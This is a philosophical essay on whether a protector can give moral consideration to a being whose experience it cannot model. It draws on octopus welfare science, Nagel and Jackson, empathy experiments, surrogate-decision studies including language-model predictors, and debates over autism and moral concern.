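# Moral consideration without comprehension of the other's inner life

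## The question and the two arguments that protection must fail

Moral consideration means taking a being into account for its own sake. Giving it without comprehension becomes a problem when an agent has power over a being whose experiences the agent cannot imagine, share or model. People are in this position with many of the animals they keep, and an artificial agent with power over people might be in the same position with them. Philosophers of mind, ethicists, psychologists and animal-welfare scientists have worked on parts of the problem.

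An aquarium keeper may be responsible for a giant Pacific octopus. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 560 million years ago, according to the Brooks Institute's *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025), a survey of the science edited by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. An octopus tastes things by touching them with its suckers. Its eyes respond to the polarisation of light (the orientation of the waves), and it registers sound as changes in pressure. The keeper has no such senses, yet she decides how warm the water is, what the animal eats, whether it has a den and, near the end, whether to go on treating it. Holst and Miller-Morgan (2020), in *The Use of a Species-Specific Health and Welfare Assessment Tool*, evaluated a scoring system for such judgements on forty giant Pacific octopuses at six aquariums, tracking their appearance, behaviour, eating, breathing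 and growth. Miller-Morgan told Oregon State University that a score of one means a healthy animal and a score of four means that staff need to talk about end-of-life care.

### Basic terms

The keeper is a *moral agent* because she can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what she does. If she can wrong the octopus, or owes it anything, the octopus is a *moral patient*. Most adult humans are both. Since how the octopus fares depends largely on what the keeper does, she is also its *protector*, whether or not she protects it well.

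A being has *moral standing* when moral agents owe it moral consideration for its own sake. A keeper who feeds an octopus only because visitors pay to see it gives it no moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a subtler case. Immanuel Kant argued against cruelty to animals on the ground that it could lead people to mistreat other humans. That may be a good reason to be kind to an octopus, but the kindness would be for the sake of humans. The entry also separates standing from special ties. The keeper has duties to the octopus that a passing visitor lacks, because she took the job. Reasons that come from the octopus's standing apply equally to the visitor, and would apply to any other moral agent, even an intelligent Martian.

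Philosophers disagree about what moral consideration is. For utilitarians, it means counting the octopus's interests when calculating which action has the best results overall. Others think there are reasons to act for the animal's sake that come before any such calculation and can conflict with it. The two arguments below can be read either way.

*Welfare* is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sentient animal need not be able to reflect on its feelings or understand anyone else's. Octopuses met seven of the eight criteria it used, which included having receptors for harmful stimuli, weighing a threat against a reward, and tending wounds. The paper argues that each marker makes sentience more probable without proving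 it, and that together they make it probable enough that ignoring the possibility would be irresponsible. The keeper is therefore very likely looking after an animal that feels something.

*Valence* is the goodness or badness of an experience for the one who has it. It is easy to confuse with arousal, which is how activated an animal is. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with horses "running happy" and horses "running scared". The two can look much the same, so an observer has to infer the valence.

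### Four meanings of "understanding"

When people say that a good keeper understands her animals, "understands" can refer to several abilities, and a keeper can have one without the others. "Empathy" is also ambiguous. *The Nature of Empathy* lists five current uses of the word, including feeling what another person feels and understanding what another person feels. This report uses four terms to distinguish the abilities.

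- *Phenomenal knowledge* is knowing what an experience is like for the one who has it.
- *Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another feels because the other feels it.
- *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another thinks or feels.
- *Predictive knowledge* is knowing what a being will do, choose or avoid, with or without knowing what any of it is like.

The keeper can have a great deal of predictive knowledge and no phenomenal knowledge. In *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, the psychologist Mather (2022) describes a feeding study in which octopuses chose crabs over clams by four to one, although crabs took more energy to prepare and eat and provided less. Nobody knows why. Crabs may taste good to an octopus, but, as Mather remarks, there is no way to ask. Octopuses also prefer dark dens slightly larger than their bodies, with a small opening. A keeper who has learned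 these facts can stock a tank and correctly predict what the octopus will eat and where it will settle, without knowing what it is like to taste a crab through a sucker.

Cognitive empathy also lets her infer what the octopus feels. Suppose it turns pale and keeps releasing ink. She checks the tank, finds the salt concentration wrong, and concludes that the animal is distressed. She may well be right, yet she has felt nothing herself and still does not know what distress is like for an octopus. The word "distress" may also fit only roughly, since the Brooks Institute cautions that human categories of emotion may describe these animals badly.

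People can easily slide from predicting an animal's behaviour to attributing feelings to it without noticing. In an experiment that the biologist Robyn Crook published in 2021, octopuses injected with acetic acid in one arm learned to avoid the chamber they associated with the injection. When the injected animals then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they got it. Knowing where such an animal will go next is predictive knowledge. The natural further conclusion, that the acid hurt and the relief was welcome, relies on cognitive empathy and needs more evidence. Sinmez and colleagues relay the criticism that no group of acid-injected octopuses went through the same sequence with salt water in place of lidocaine, so the preference may not specifically reflect the value of pain relief.

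The keeper can feel affective empathy while understanding little else about the octopus. When it bolts across the tank, she may feel a jolt of alarm along with it without knowing what frightened it or what it will do next. She can also mistake another feeling for empathy. She may look at a solitary octopus in a bare tank, feel lonely on its behalf, and think of buying it a companion. Guidelines recommend housing most octopuses alone, because a second one can cause distress, fights and sometimes a death. If the octopus was not lonely, her feeling was not empathy by the definition above.

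Phenomenal knowledge without the others is easier to find between humans. Someone who has had a toothache knows what it is like, but can still fail to notice that the colleague beside them has one.

### Three separate questions

The keeper's knowledge and skill determine whether she can care for the octopus well, and her motives explain why she tries. Why the octopus deserves her care is a separate question, about the octopus itself or her relation to it.

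An indifferent keeper who follows a good manual may care for an octopus better than a devoted keeper who gives the solitary animal a companion. Devotion also does not establish that the octopus has moral standing, since people can be devoted to a car. If the octopus does have standing, it keeps that standing under a keeper who feels nothing for it.

Here, *regard* means a protector's lasting motive to give a being moral consideration, so a moment of pity does not count. The *ground of regard* is the fact that entitles the being to that consideration. Candidates include sentience, certain relations between the being and its protector, and a good of its own, which a being has whether or not it feels anything.

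### What "reliably" demands

A keeper can succeed on average and still be unreliable. Reliable protection has to work in situations new to the protector and under pressure.

Octopus keepers can face many new situations. A keeper who has looked after only adult male common octopuses might follow three rules: give the animal a den on the bottom, keep it alone, and worry if it hides and stops eating. These rules could work well for years. But hatchlings swim in open water for their first few weeks, where a den on the bottom is useless to them. A female with eggs blocks the entrance to her den and stops hunting, as Mather describes, so hiding and not eating are normal for her. The rule about solitude may not apply to every species either, since observers have found some wild octopuses living at high density in clustered dens.

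Pressure can come from outside, as when proper care becomes expensive or a buyer wants more animals per tank. It can also come from the protector's own power to change the signs it relies on. Sinmez and colleagues point out that sedatives can sharply reduce a horse's movement without necessarily abolishing its perception. If a manager rewards keepers for calm-looking animals, a keeper with access to sedatives can use them to produce that calm. Calmness may have been a fair guide to welfare while nobody was trying to produce it, but once the keeper medicates for it, every animal can look well without being any better off.

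Averages hide both kinds of failure because ordinary days far outnumber bad ones, but a single bad day may kill an animal that cannot leave or complain.

### The information argument

The first argument that protection must fail concerns what the protector can know.

1. Reliable protection requires telling what is good and bad for the being.
2. What is good and bad for the being is how its life feels.
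3. Telling this requires modelling the being's experiences.
4. The protector cannot model them.

Therefore the protector cannot protect the being reliably.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The conclusion is compatible with luck and with long runs of success in familiar conditions.

Premise 1 is the most limited claim. A keeper who cannot tell which temperatures harm the octopus will keep the water at a safe temperature only by accident or by copying someone who can tell.

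Premise 2 is a theory of welfare. It implies that a parasite would harm the octopus only if it caused unpleasant moments or prevented pleasant ones. Those who think that living things have a good of their own apart from feeling would disagree.

In premise 3, to model an experience is to represent what it is like, at least well enough to tell better from worse. The premise denies that an observer can read welfare directly off behaviour and physiology. One argument for it is that every outward sign has several possible explanations. An animal that keeps still may be calm, tired, ill, sedated or frozen with fear. Octopuses in poor conditions sometimes eat parts of their own bodies, which keepers traditionally put down to stress, but some researchers now suspect an infection. Formal pain scales have the same problem. Researchers have mostly validated pain scores for farm animals by testing whether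 observers agree and whether the scores separate animals presumed to be in pain from controls. Sinmez and colleagues note that this does not calibrate a score against how much an animal feels. A defender of premise 3 would say that an observer with no grasp of the experience has nothing to check the signs against.

The best-known support for premise 4 is Thomas Nagel's claim that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes a similar point made by biologists. In a 1984 review of the evidence on pain in invertebrates, Eisemann and colleagues held that no conclusive answer was possible because no one can experience another organism's subjective experience. Taken literally, that is also true between two humans, yet humans can imagine each other's toothaches. Premise 4 must therefore make the stronger claim that the protector cannot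 even represent the experience, because nothing in its own life is similar enough to draw on.

### The motive argument

The second argument is about whether the protector will care.

A. Regard for another being requires feeling with it.

B. A protector that cannot model the other being cannot feel with it.

Therefore such a protector has no regard for the being.

"Feeling with" is affective empathy. Premise A has a long history. In the eighteenth century, David Hume compared human minds to mirrors of one another and argued that what he called sympathy was the source of both moral distinctions and their power to move people. Michael Slote's ethics of caring is a related modern view that uses empathy as a moral criterion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*. Slote uses empathy to judge actions, whereas premise A is a claim about what a motive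 needs in order to exist.

Premise B depends on how empathy works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of empathy centres on Theodor Lipps, who thought of it as a kind of resonance in which one person recreates another's thoughts and emotions. If Lipps is right, a protector with nothing suitable to recreate them from cannot empathize. Some phenomenologists, philosophers who start from a close description of experience as people live it, firmly reject Lipps's view.

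The argument shows only that regard is absent, not that protection fails. A keeper without regard may still look after the octopus for her wages or because the law requires it. European Union rules on animal research, for instance, cover octopuses. To show that protection fails, the argument also needs the claim that care given for such reasons stops when the reasons do. Such care would not meet the demand for success under pressure. For example, an octopus farm run purely for profit would give its animals good water only as long as doing so was profitable.

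Premises 4 and B both rest on the protector's inability to model the other being, but overcoming that inability would not refute both arguments. A keeper who could model the octopus's distress in every detail would be a counterexample to premise 4, but she might still feel nothing. If premise A is true, she would then have no regard for the animal, despite having all the information she needed.

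## Knowing what another's experience is like

Premise 3 of the information argument says that a protector has to model a being's experiences to tell what is good or bad for it, and premise 4 says that the protector cannot do this. Much of the support for these premises comes from two thought experiments by Thomas Nagel and Frank Jackson. Nagel and Jackson were arguing about *physicalism*, the view that everything in the world, minds included, is physical. They weren't discussing how to look after anyone, so the implications for a protector aren't obvious.

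### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, starts by defining an organism as having conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Nagel picked bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, and yet they perceive the world very differently from humans. Most bats use sonar. They shriek at high frequency and use the echoes to judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as humans do by sight.

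1. People build what they imagine out of what they have experienced.
2. Sonar works like no human sense, and there is no reason to think it feels like anything a human has experienced or could imagine.
3. So nobody can reach the bat's experience by adding to, subtracting from or modifying human experience.
4. The most a human can form is a schematic idea of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel argues that people cannot answer step 3 by trying harder to imagine being a bat. A person can picture having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Even if she could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in her present make-up would let her imagine what the later stages would be like.

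According to Nagel, people can tell from a bat's structure and behaviour that its sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and they can reasonably believe that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But they cannot conceive the specific character that each of these has for the bat. He does not think that experience is private to one individual. Similar creatures share a type of point of view, so one person can often know the quality of another's experience, though with less success the more the two differ. In a footnote, he allows that imagining another species' experience may be easier than the main text suggests. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly.

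The distinction between a schematic idea and the specific character of an experience creates a problem for the information argument. In premise 3, modeling an experience meant representing what it is like at least well enough to tell better from worse. A schematic idea that includes pain, fear and hunger seems to do that, though coarsely. If such an idea counts as a model, humans can model bats, and premise 4 is false of bats. If a model must capture the specific character, premise 4 is true of bats, but premise 3 becomes the much less defensible claim that nobody can tell whether a bat is badly off without grasping exactly how its pain feels. The argument needs one reading of "model" that makes both premises true, and it is not clear that any reading does so for bats.

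Premise 4 is more plausible for stranger beings. Nagel expects that if conscious life exists elsewhere in the universe, humans could not describe some of it even in their most general terms for experience. Likewise, Martians studying humans might not share the human concepts of perception and appetite. If they concluded that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, every human would know they were wrong. A protector in the Martians' position might lack even the schematic idea, and then premise 4 would hold on either reading.

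### Jackson's Mary

Nagel's difficulty concerns imagination. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, argues that no amount of physical information would get a protector around it. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the itchiness of an itch.) One of Jackson's examples is Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Fred can sort ripe tomatoes into two piles, and he makes the same two piles again after someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded. Scientists could learn how his eyes separate the wavelengths and exactly how he is disposed to behave. They could then predict everything they wanted to about him and still not know what the extra colour is like.

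Jackson imagines Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including the *functional role* of each brain state, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thinks she obviously learns something. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concludes that some facts are not physical.

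Jackson (1986) explains in *What Mary Didn't Know*, a reply to critics, that the important part of what Mary learned is about other people. While she was studying them, their experiences of tomatoes and skies had a feature that was obvious to them but hidden from her. If Jackson is right, a protector with complete scientific knowledge of a being could still not know some facts about how that being's life feels.

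David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that Mary learns a fact, arguing instead that she gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red. A protector without phenomenal knowledge would then lack a skill but might still know every fact about the being in its care. Jackson replies by supposing that Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she might worry about whether she knows what other people experience or is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities are the same either way, so she must be worrying about a fact. Jackson concedes that this is not a proof, and he later gave up the whole argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that in our world the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough physical information. That would make premise 4 false in principle for a protector with enough scientific knowledge and deductive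 power, but it would be of little practical help to someone running an aquarium.

For someone protecting another, what Mary knew before she left the room matters as much as what she learned afterwards. She could know which colours people confuse and which ones they will pay extra for. Jackson allows that black-and-white lectures could also teach her some facts about the qualities themselves, such as that yellow is nearly as different from blue as white is from black. With a few more facts like that, she could choose a suitable paint for a friend's kitchen.

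### Knowing that an experience is bad

Jackson says that the same argument applies to bodily sensations, and mentions the hurtfulness of pains. So we can imagine a second Mary, who has never felt anything unpleasant but knows every physical fact about pain. Can she know that a burn is bad for the person who has it?

There is a strong case that the second Mary, who has never felt pain, can know that it is bad. She knows that people snatch their hands away from hot pans, go to great trouble to get rid of the pain afterwards, and say that it is awful. If lectures can teach the first Mary, who has never seen colour, how colours compare, they can teach the second Mary that a burn is worse than a scratch and that an hour of pain is worse than a minute. She could run a burns ward with that knowledge. She would not know what the pain feels like, but it is hard to name a decision on the ward that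 depends on knowing this.

Nagel imagines someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locking a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finding a butterfly there weeks later. If she knows the safe stayed shut, she has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without any idea how that could be so. Nagel used the example to argue that there may be evidence for physicalism even though nobody understands how it could be true. Similarly, the second Mary may have excellent evidence that burns are bad without understanding what their badness consists in.

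The second Mary's task is easier still if pain is bad simply because the person who has it dislikes it, whatever it feels like. She then only has to find out what people dislike. *Pain, dislike and experience* (Kahane, 2009) describes this view. Its defenders point to two widely held claims, that people can have the sensation of pain without disliking it and that the sensation is not intrinsically bad when they do.

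Kahane rejects that view, arguing that someone can accept both claims and still hold that pain is bad because of how it feels. If pain is bad for that reason, the second Mary observes only signs of what she wants to know about, and she needs a reason to trust them.

Jackson's 1982 paper makes this gap as wide as it can be by defending the possibility that qualia have no effects on the physical world. A brain process would cause both the hurt of a burn and the pulling away, and the hurt itself would not cause the movement. Jackson compares this to a western in which Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and then John Wayne's head moves the same way. The projector produces both images, so the fist on the screen does not move the head, but a viewer who has seen them together often enough can still predict one from the other. Most people can likewise predict hurt from a flinch, because they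 have experienced the two together. The second Mary has only ever seen flinches, so she has to rely on other people's reports that hurt comes with them, and bats cannot give her such reports.

Even in everyday examples, people who know about a feeling they don't share rely on feelings they have had. Someone who enjoys coriander can know that it tastes horrible to a friend, but she understands what that means because she has tasted other horrible things.

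The two cases conflict less than they appear to. Both allow that the second Mary could do well with human patients, who can tell her when she is wrong. The case against her shows that a protector needs some reliable link between outward signs and valence, but not that she needs to know the specific quality of a pain. A person who has been in pain can learn that link from her own life and apply it, with some risk, to a bat. So premise 3 looks false if it requires knowing the specific character of an experience, and plausible if it requires only some understanding of better and worse that is based on something other than the signs themselves.

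At the end of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel speculatively proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences, at least in part, to beings that cannot have them, without relying on empathy or imagination. It could begin with an attempt to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel dismisses comparisons like "red is like the sound of a trumpet" and expects structural features to be easier to convey, although something would always be left out. How bad an experience is, how long it lasts and how it ranks against another seem to be structural features. If they are, a description of a bat's pain could omit its quality and still include most of what someone trying to protect it needs to know.

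### Does imagining help?

If modelling another's experience is the way to find out how they are faring, people should judge each other more accurately when they try harder to do it. Psychologists can test this with humans, who have similar senses and emotions to draw on and can say afterwards whether a guess was right.

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) first described one of eight tests of understanding other people to each of 336 online participants and asked for a prediction. About 68% predicted that people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would score higher than people without that instruction. The rest split about evenly between expecting a lower score and no difference.

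The researchers then ran 25 experiments. The first 15 mostly used standard tests with strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces or postures, picked the word that best fitted a pair of eyes, told real smiles from fake ones in short videos, or judged whether someone on video was lying. One group read instructions to take the person's perspective as if they were that person, and a control group did not. The two groups totaled 1,103 people.

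The instruction led the perspective-takers to report trying harder to see things from the other side, and they took longer. On average they were slightly less accurate than the control group (d = −0.26, where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations), but the effect was inconsistent across experiments. In one run of the smile test, the perspective-takers averaged 12.2 correct out of 20 videos and the control group 13.7. In the next run, the perspective-takers averaged 14.1 and the control group 12.4.

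Some of these experiments also gave other groups instructions closer to affective empathy. Asking people to empathise with the person in the photograph or to copy that person's expression did not significantly improve their performance, and asking them to consult their own feelings made it significantly worse.

A photograph of a stranger provides little information, so the next nine experiments used people who had interacted with each other. They were couples, strangers who had just had a short conversation, or business students who had acted out a performance review together. Participants predicted each other's opinions, or how much the other would like various activities, films, jokes, videos and works of art. Perspective-taking slightly reduced accuracy on one of three measures and made no significant difference on the other two. Across all 25 experiments, its effect on accuracy was d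 = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13.

The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

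| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of that number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

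Asking made predictions much more accurate, but only for the statements the couple had discussed. The set was designed so that knowing a person's answer to one statement would be little help in predicting the others. Despite the gain in accuracy, people who had just heard their partner's opinions were no more confident in their predictions than people who had imagined those opinions.

Eyal and colleagues suggest that taking another's perspective changes which beliefs people draw on without giving them more accurate ones. It can make them less self-centred. In one task, participants knew that a girl's violin had been moved, and those told to take her perspective were less likely to assume that she knew it too. But being less self-centred improves a guess only when the two people differ. Married couples tend to have similar opinions, and in an older study they would have predicted each other's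 better by simply assuming that they agreed.

The experiments are limited evidence about premise 3 because they compare extra imagining with the usual amount. People in the control groups were already guessing about other minds, and presumably nearly all of them knew what it is like to be afraid or amused. The experiments therefore don't show how well someone who had never been afraid would recognise a frightened face. They do count against the idea that a protector judges another's experience more accurately by trying harder to imagine it.

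Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, seem at first to have found the opposite. In five experiments, people estimated a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. Looking at the pictures made them substantially more accurate, and those who watched faces overestimated how well they had done. According to Zhou and colleagues, faces reveal less than people suppose, and people's reactions to the same situation are more alike than they suppose.

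The two sets of results fit together, because seeing the pictures gave people new information and trying to imagine did not. The picture results are still probably the best evidence for premise 3 in this literature, since people could use their own reactions to gauge someone else's. This worked because the two people react alike, which we can't assume of a human and a bat. It can fail even between humans, as in Eyal and colleagues' example of a sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold to find out what lifelong blindness is like.

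The pictures could also help someone predict a stranger's reactions without feeling anything herself. A table of people's average ratings of the 50 pictures would presumably predict those reactions fairly well. Other people's reports can even be a better guide than imagination to one's own future feelings. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and others, which Eyal and colleagues describe, people predicted how they would feel about an event they had not yet experienced. They predicted more accurately with another person's report of the event than with details about it, although they expected the reverse.

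### Predicting what patients would choose

Hospitals depend on this kind of prediction when a patient can no longer speak. Doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative, for a *substituted judgment*, the decision that the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. Surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time.

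That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and if most patients want the same thing, someone who always gives the popular answer will do better than that without having met the patient. The surrogates were also predicting what other humans would want, often members of their own family. If shared experience were enough for accuracy, they should have been very accurate.

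Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better, and neither did those who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient beforehand. Asking probably helped the couples so much more because they had discussed the exact statements that came up in the test, and they gained nothing on the others. A family that has agreed that nobody wants to be "kept alive by machines" may have decided very little about whether to treat a particular case of pneumonia.

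Surrogates' poor accuracy is one reason to try statistics instead. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would infer a patient's likely choice from data about the wider population. Some critics objected that this would not respect the patient's autonomy, because the prediction would not be based on the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu responded with a proposal for a personalised version that would use material about the individual. Critics of that version reply that doctors can read any specific evidence of a patient's wishes themselves, and that without such evidence a model has little to learn from.

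*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, about the level of a human surrogate. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off.

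It is not clear how much of this is knowledge of the individual. In a later conference abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues point out that the earlier work used homogeneous preference data. When most patients want similar things, a model can score well by learning what the average patient wants, yet still be wrong about a patient who wants something else.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) looked at individuals, though on a moral question about how other people should be treated. Researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney and had the models predict further decisions by the same person. The examples helped little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 82% right, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained information that the language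 models failed to extract. The small network supports premise 3 because it only maps features of the candidates to choices, and nobody would say that it models what it is like to be the person choosing.

The developers' own page, the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports a higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement may be a looser standard than prediction, because people who see a recommendation before giving their own view can be swayed by it.

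These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because kidney questions repeat the same few features many times and decisions about life support don't. But together they make it hard to maintain that predicting a person's choices requires knowing what their experience is like. Relatives who have a lot in common with a patient still get one answer in three wrong, and a system with no experiences can match their accuracy on a well-structured task.

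### Beings that cannot answer

All of these predictors depend on what people said or chose when asked. The answers serve both as examples to learn from and as the standard for measuring accuracy. The person answering knows how her life feels and turns that into a reply, so in effect the predictor doesn't need phenomenal knowledge.

An unconscious patient cannot reply, but she may have said something relevant last year, and researchers can put the same questions to thousands of people like her. No octopus has ever described its experience. A keeper can offer an octopus choices and learn to predict them very well, as with the octopuses that preferred crabs to clams, but accurate predictions don't show whether the animal is better off for having chosen as it did.

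Even the human standard is weak, because the surrogate studies used hypothetical scenarios, so patients had to imagine a future illness when they answered. A surrogate who predicts a patient's answer perfectly also reproduces any mistake the patient made in imagining the illness. With humans, asking people who already live with the illness is a partial remedy.

When a being cannot tell us how it feels, we need another way to link its outward signs to valence. Scientists who study animals and unresponsive patients have devised tests for this, but the tests also need a reason to think that a given sign goes with a good or bad feeling. The most readily available reason is similarity to humans, who can report both kinds of feeling. This reason is stronger for a bat, which is a fellow mammal, than for an octopus.

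## Moral concern without shared feeling

A protector who can tell how a being is faring still needs a motive to act on what she knows. According to Premise A of the motive argument, this motive, called regard, requires affective empathy. Someone could reject the premise and still think regard requires feelings of some kind, such as wanting the animal to do well. People often confuse these two claims, but there is much better evidence against the first than against the second.

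### Hume and Kant on what moves people

Hume held that belief alone never moves anyone to act. A keeper who knows that an animal's water is too warm will adjust the thermostat only if she also wants something, such as the animal's comfort. In moral matters, sympathy supplies the desire. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, explains that Hume thought people had to correct their sympathy by judging from a "general point of view", as free as possible from their own biases. Driver takes Hume's core claim to be that reason is not the source of anyone's basic desires. That claim leaves open whether a desire to help has to come from sharing the feelings of the person who needs help.

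Kant thought reason could motivate moral action. A person asks whether she could will that everyone act on the principle she is about to act on. If not, she has a duty not to act on it, and respect for that duty can move her even when she has no inclination to comply. For Kant, only actions done from duty have moral worth. Hildebrand, in *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse*, gives the example of a friend who visits you in hospital without feeling like it, because it is the right thing to do. Most people would rather have a visitor who cared, but Hildebrand replies that it matters more whether the friend understands the worth of other people and consistently contributes to their well-being. Kant also thought people had an indirect duty to cultivate their sympathy, by going to sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them.

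### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, tried to settle this dispute by comparing clinical psychopaths with autistic people. Psychologists identify psychopaths using a checklist of traits that includes shallow emotions, manipulativeness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. The autistic people in the comparison were those whom researchers then called "high-functioning", a label that has since become controversial. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out the argument roughly as follows.

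1. Psychopaths lack moral concern, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. Autistic people do not lack moral concern.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths lack moral concern, and moral concern does not require empathy.

Kennett's own explanation is that autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack. They can see that other people's interests, like their own, give them reasons to act, even when they find it hard to tell what those interests are.

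Two of Kennett's examples come from autistic people's accounts of themselves. Temple Grandin built a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behaved in different circumstances, and replayed them to work out what someone in a similar situation would do. Jim Sinclair described meeting a person sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what, and the person was too distraught to answer questions. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees in this a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be, with reasoning used where other people would use empathy.

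Larger studies are better evidence for the claim about moral concern than these anecdotes. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* (Jefferson and Sifferd, 2023) reviews evidence that autistic people are no more likely than others to behave immorally or criminally, and that they make roughly the same judgments about which actions are wrong. In one study, autistic children judged harming others more severely than non-autistic children did.

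De Vignemont and Frith (2007), in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, describe a puzzle. If empathy is the only source of morality, people without empathy should have no morality. Yet according to the research of the time, autistic people lacked empathy but had a sense of morality. Kennett rejects the claim that morality comes from empathy, while other philosophers have rejected the claim that autistic people lack empathy.

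### Which empathy?

Kennett's first two premises use "empathy" for different abilities. Psychopaths can be very good at cognitive empathy, which they need to manipulate people. Bollard describes an experiment in which 25 psychopaths inferred the mental states of characters in stories as accurately as 25 other people did. But in other studies, psychopaths showed unusually weak bodily responses to distress in people's faces and voices.

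Some of the evidence on autistic people shows the opposite pattern. In one study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice the parent's distress. When it was obvious enough for them to notice, they reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children did.

In *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, Aaltola (2014) argues that affective empathy is the basis for the rest of moral agency. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* also explains the moral difference between the two groups by distinguishing kinds of empathy. If these papers are right, Kennett's comparison supports premise A, because the people who lack affective empathy are the ones who lack moral concern.

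Recent research makes this division hard to maintain. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people reported much lower cognitive empathy than non-autistic people (a gap of −1.08 standard deviations), but they also reported lower affective empathy (−1.03 for positive emotions and −0.51 for negative ones). In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, 34 autistic people scored lower on both kinds of empathy than 33 non-autistic people when they imagined someone in a briefly described emotional situation.

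Other studies have found that autistic people have as much emotional empathy as anyone else, or more. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* suggests that the results conflict partly because some studies of emotional empathy measure how upset people become at another's suffering, while others measure how much compassion they feel. An emergency nurse might score low on distress and high on compassion.

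If autistic people do tend to have less affective empathy, that helps Kennett only a little. To refute premise A, she needs people who have moral concern and no affective empathy at all, and a group's average doesn't show whether the group contains any such people. *Empathy and Autism* also found that affective empathy varies more among autistic people than among others, so some autistic people may have a great deal of it. A better test would select the people with the least affective empathy, autistic or not, and examine how they treat others when treating them well requires a sacrifice.

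### Concern or rule-following?

Another objection is that apparent moral concern may be something else. Victoria McGeer worried that some of autistic people's apparently moral behaviour might come from a need to follow rules they had been taught, without a shared understanding of what the rules were for. David Shoemaker drew on this worry to argue that autistic people's commitment to rules may not be a moral concern at all. Michael Slote suspected that Kennett's examples showed a desire to fit in. Bollard points out that Sinclair's touch could have come from a desire to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or simply to comfort the person.

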